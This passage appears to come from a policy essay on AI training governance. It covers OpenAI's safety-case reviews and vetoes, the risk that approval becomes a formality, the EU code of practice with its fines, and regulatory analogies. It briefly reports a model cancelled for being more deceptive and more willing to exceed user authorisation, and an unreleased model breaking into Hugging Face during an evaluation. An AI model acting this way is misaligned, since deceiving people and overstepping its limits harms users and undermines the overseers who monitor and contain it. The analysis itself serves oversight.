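1. The team running the training writes the safety documentation, covering how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
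2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the documentation. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. If someone finds a problem that might invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI immediately starts a plan to pause every affected run.

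The individual vetoes could make a difference. If each of three reviewers has an independent one-in-five chance of noticing a fatal flaw, at least one will notice it about 49 percent of the time. But the reviewers are not fully independent, since they work for the same company and want its models to succeed. Auditors are supposed to get enough access to check the argument, but they don't have a veto.

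OpenAI enforces this requirement through its computer systems as well as its management. Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case before it can run. In September, the company had called safety cases "an aspirational north star", so an approved case might still fall well short of what an aviation or nuclear regulator would accept.

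Safety cases are also hard to write for training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) both define safety cases in terms of deployment. During training, the model keeps changing, and the developer has to argue about abilities it doesn't have yet. A safety case could limit how far a run may go before the developer has to update the argument, but this would reintroduce capability thresholds in a different form.

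The main risk is that approval becomes a formality. A developer that stops at a best estimate of 0.025 will stop unnecessarily about 39 times in 40, and it can avoid almost all of these halts by accepting weaker arguments. The pressure that would otherwise lead it to set a later threshold then leads it to lower the standard of proof. Outsiders would struggle to detect this unless they could read the safety cases, including any that the reviewers rejected.

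OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers found in tests that it was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and more willing to go beyond what users had authorised. This shows that an internal check can stop a release, but the decision was fairly easy because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base. We still don't know how the reviewers would act if a veto meant giving up a lead.

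The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the new guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. OpenAI said only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about internal use and external release, so those reviews may be a weaker check than the one on training.

The US government's October guidance contains a much weaker version of the reversed default. It recommends that companies start or resume a training run only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. This rightly puts the burden on those who want to proceed, but a company whose leaders are easily satisfied would never have to stop.

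The Clean Air Act shows one way to put the burden of delay on those who cause it. After 1990, if the EPA missed the deadline for an industry's standard by 18 months, plants in that industry had to apply for permits with limits set case by case by the permitting authority, so delay no longer let them carry on without limits. An AI law could similarly block a training run that lacks a safety case, without requiring anyone to prove that the run is dangerous.

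### Risk tiers in the EU's code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in effect combines an early warning with a mild form of the reversed default. Its signatories define their risk tiers mainly by capability and estimate when they will reach the next tier. They agree to proceed only if the risk is acceptable after allowing a safety margin, and to act when they can foresee that it soon won't be.

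Developers still write the tiers and make the judgement, but the law gives the European Commission some power to challenge both. The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Following the code is one way for them to show that they comply. The Commission can evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act, these powers apply from 2 August 2026. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the tiers.

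A fine makes it more expensive to continue. In the worked example, a developer that counts only a tenth of the loss never halts. If it expects to pay a fine of 60 units for continuing, it halts when the probability is above 0.40, and if it expects a fine of 95, it halts above 0.05. The fine therefore partly makes the developer act as if it counted the harm to others, if the Commission can detect a breach and is willing to act.

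The developer could still try to avoid the fine by setting its tiers too high, so the Commission would also have to be able to challenge where the tiers are set. It would need its own view of when a model becomes dangerous, or it would be enforcing whatever threshold the company chose.

The code may do less to control what happens before release. OpenAI applies the processes in its Frontier Governance Framework to models it has deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks of a model getting around human oversight. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased and running in an evaluation, so a rule with this scope might not have covered it.
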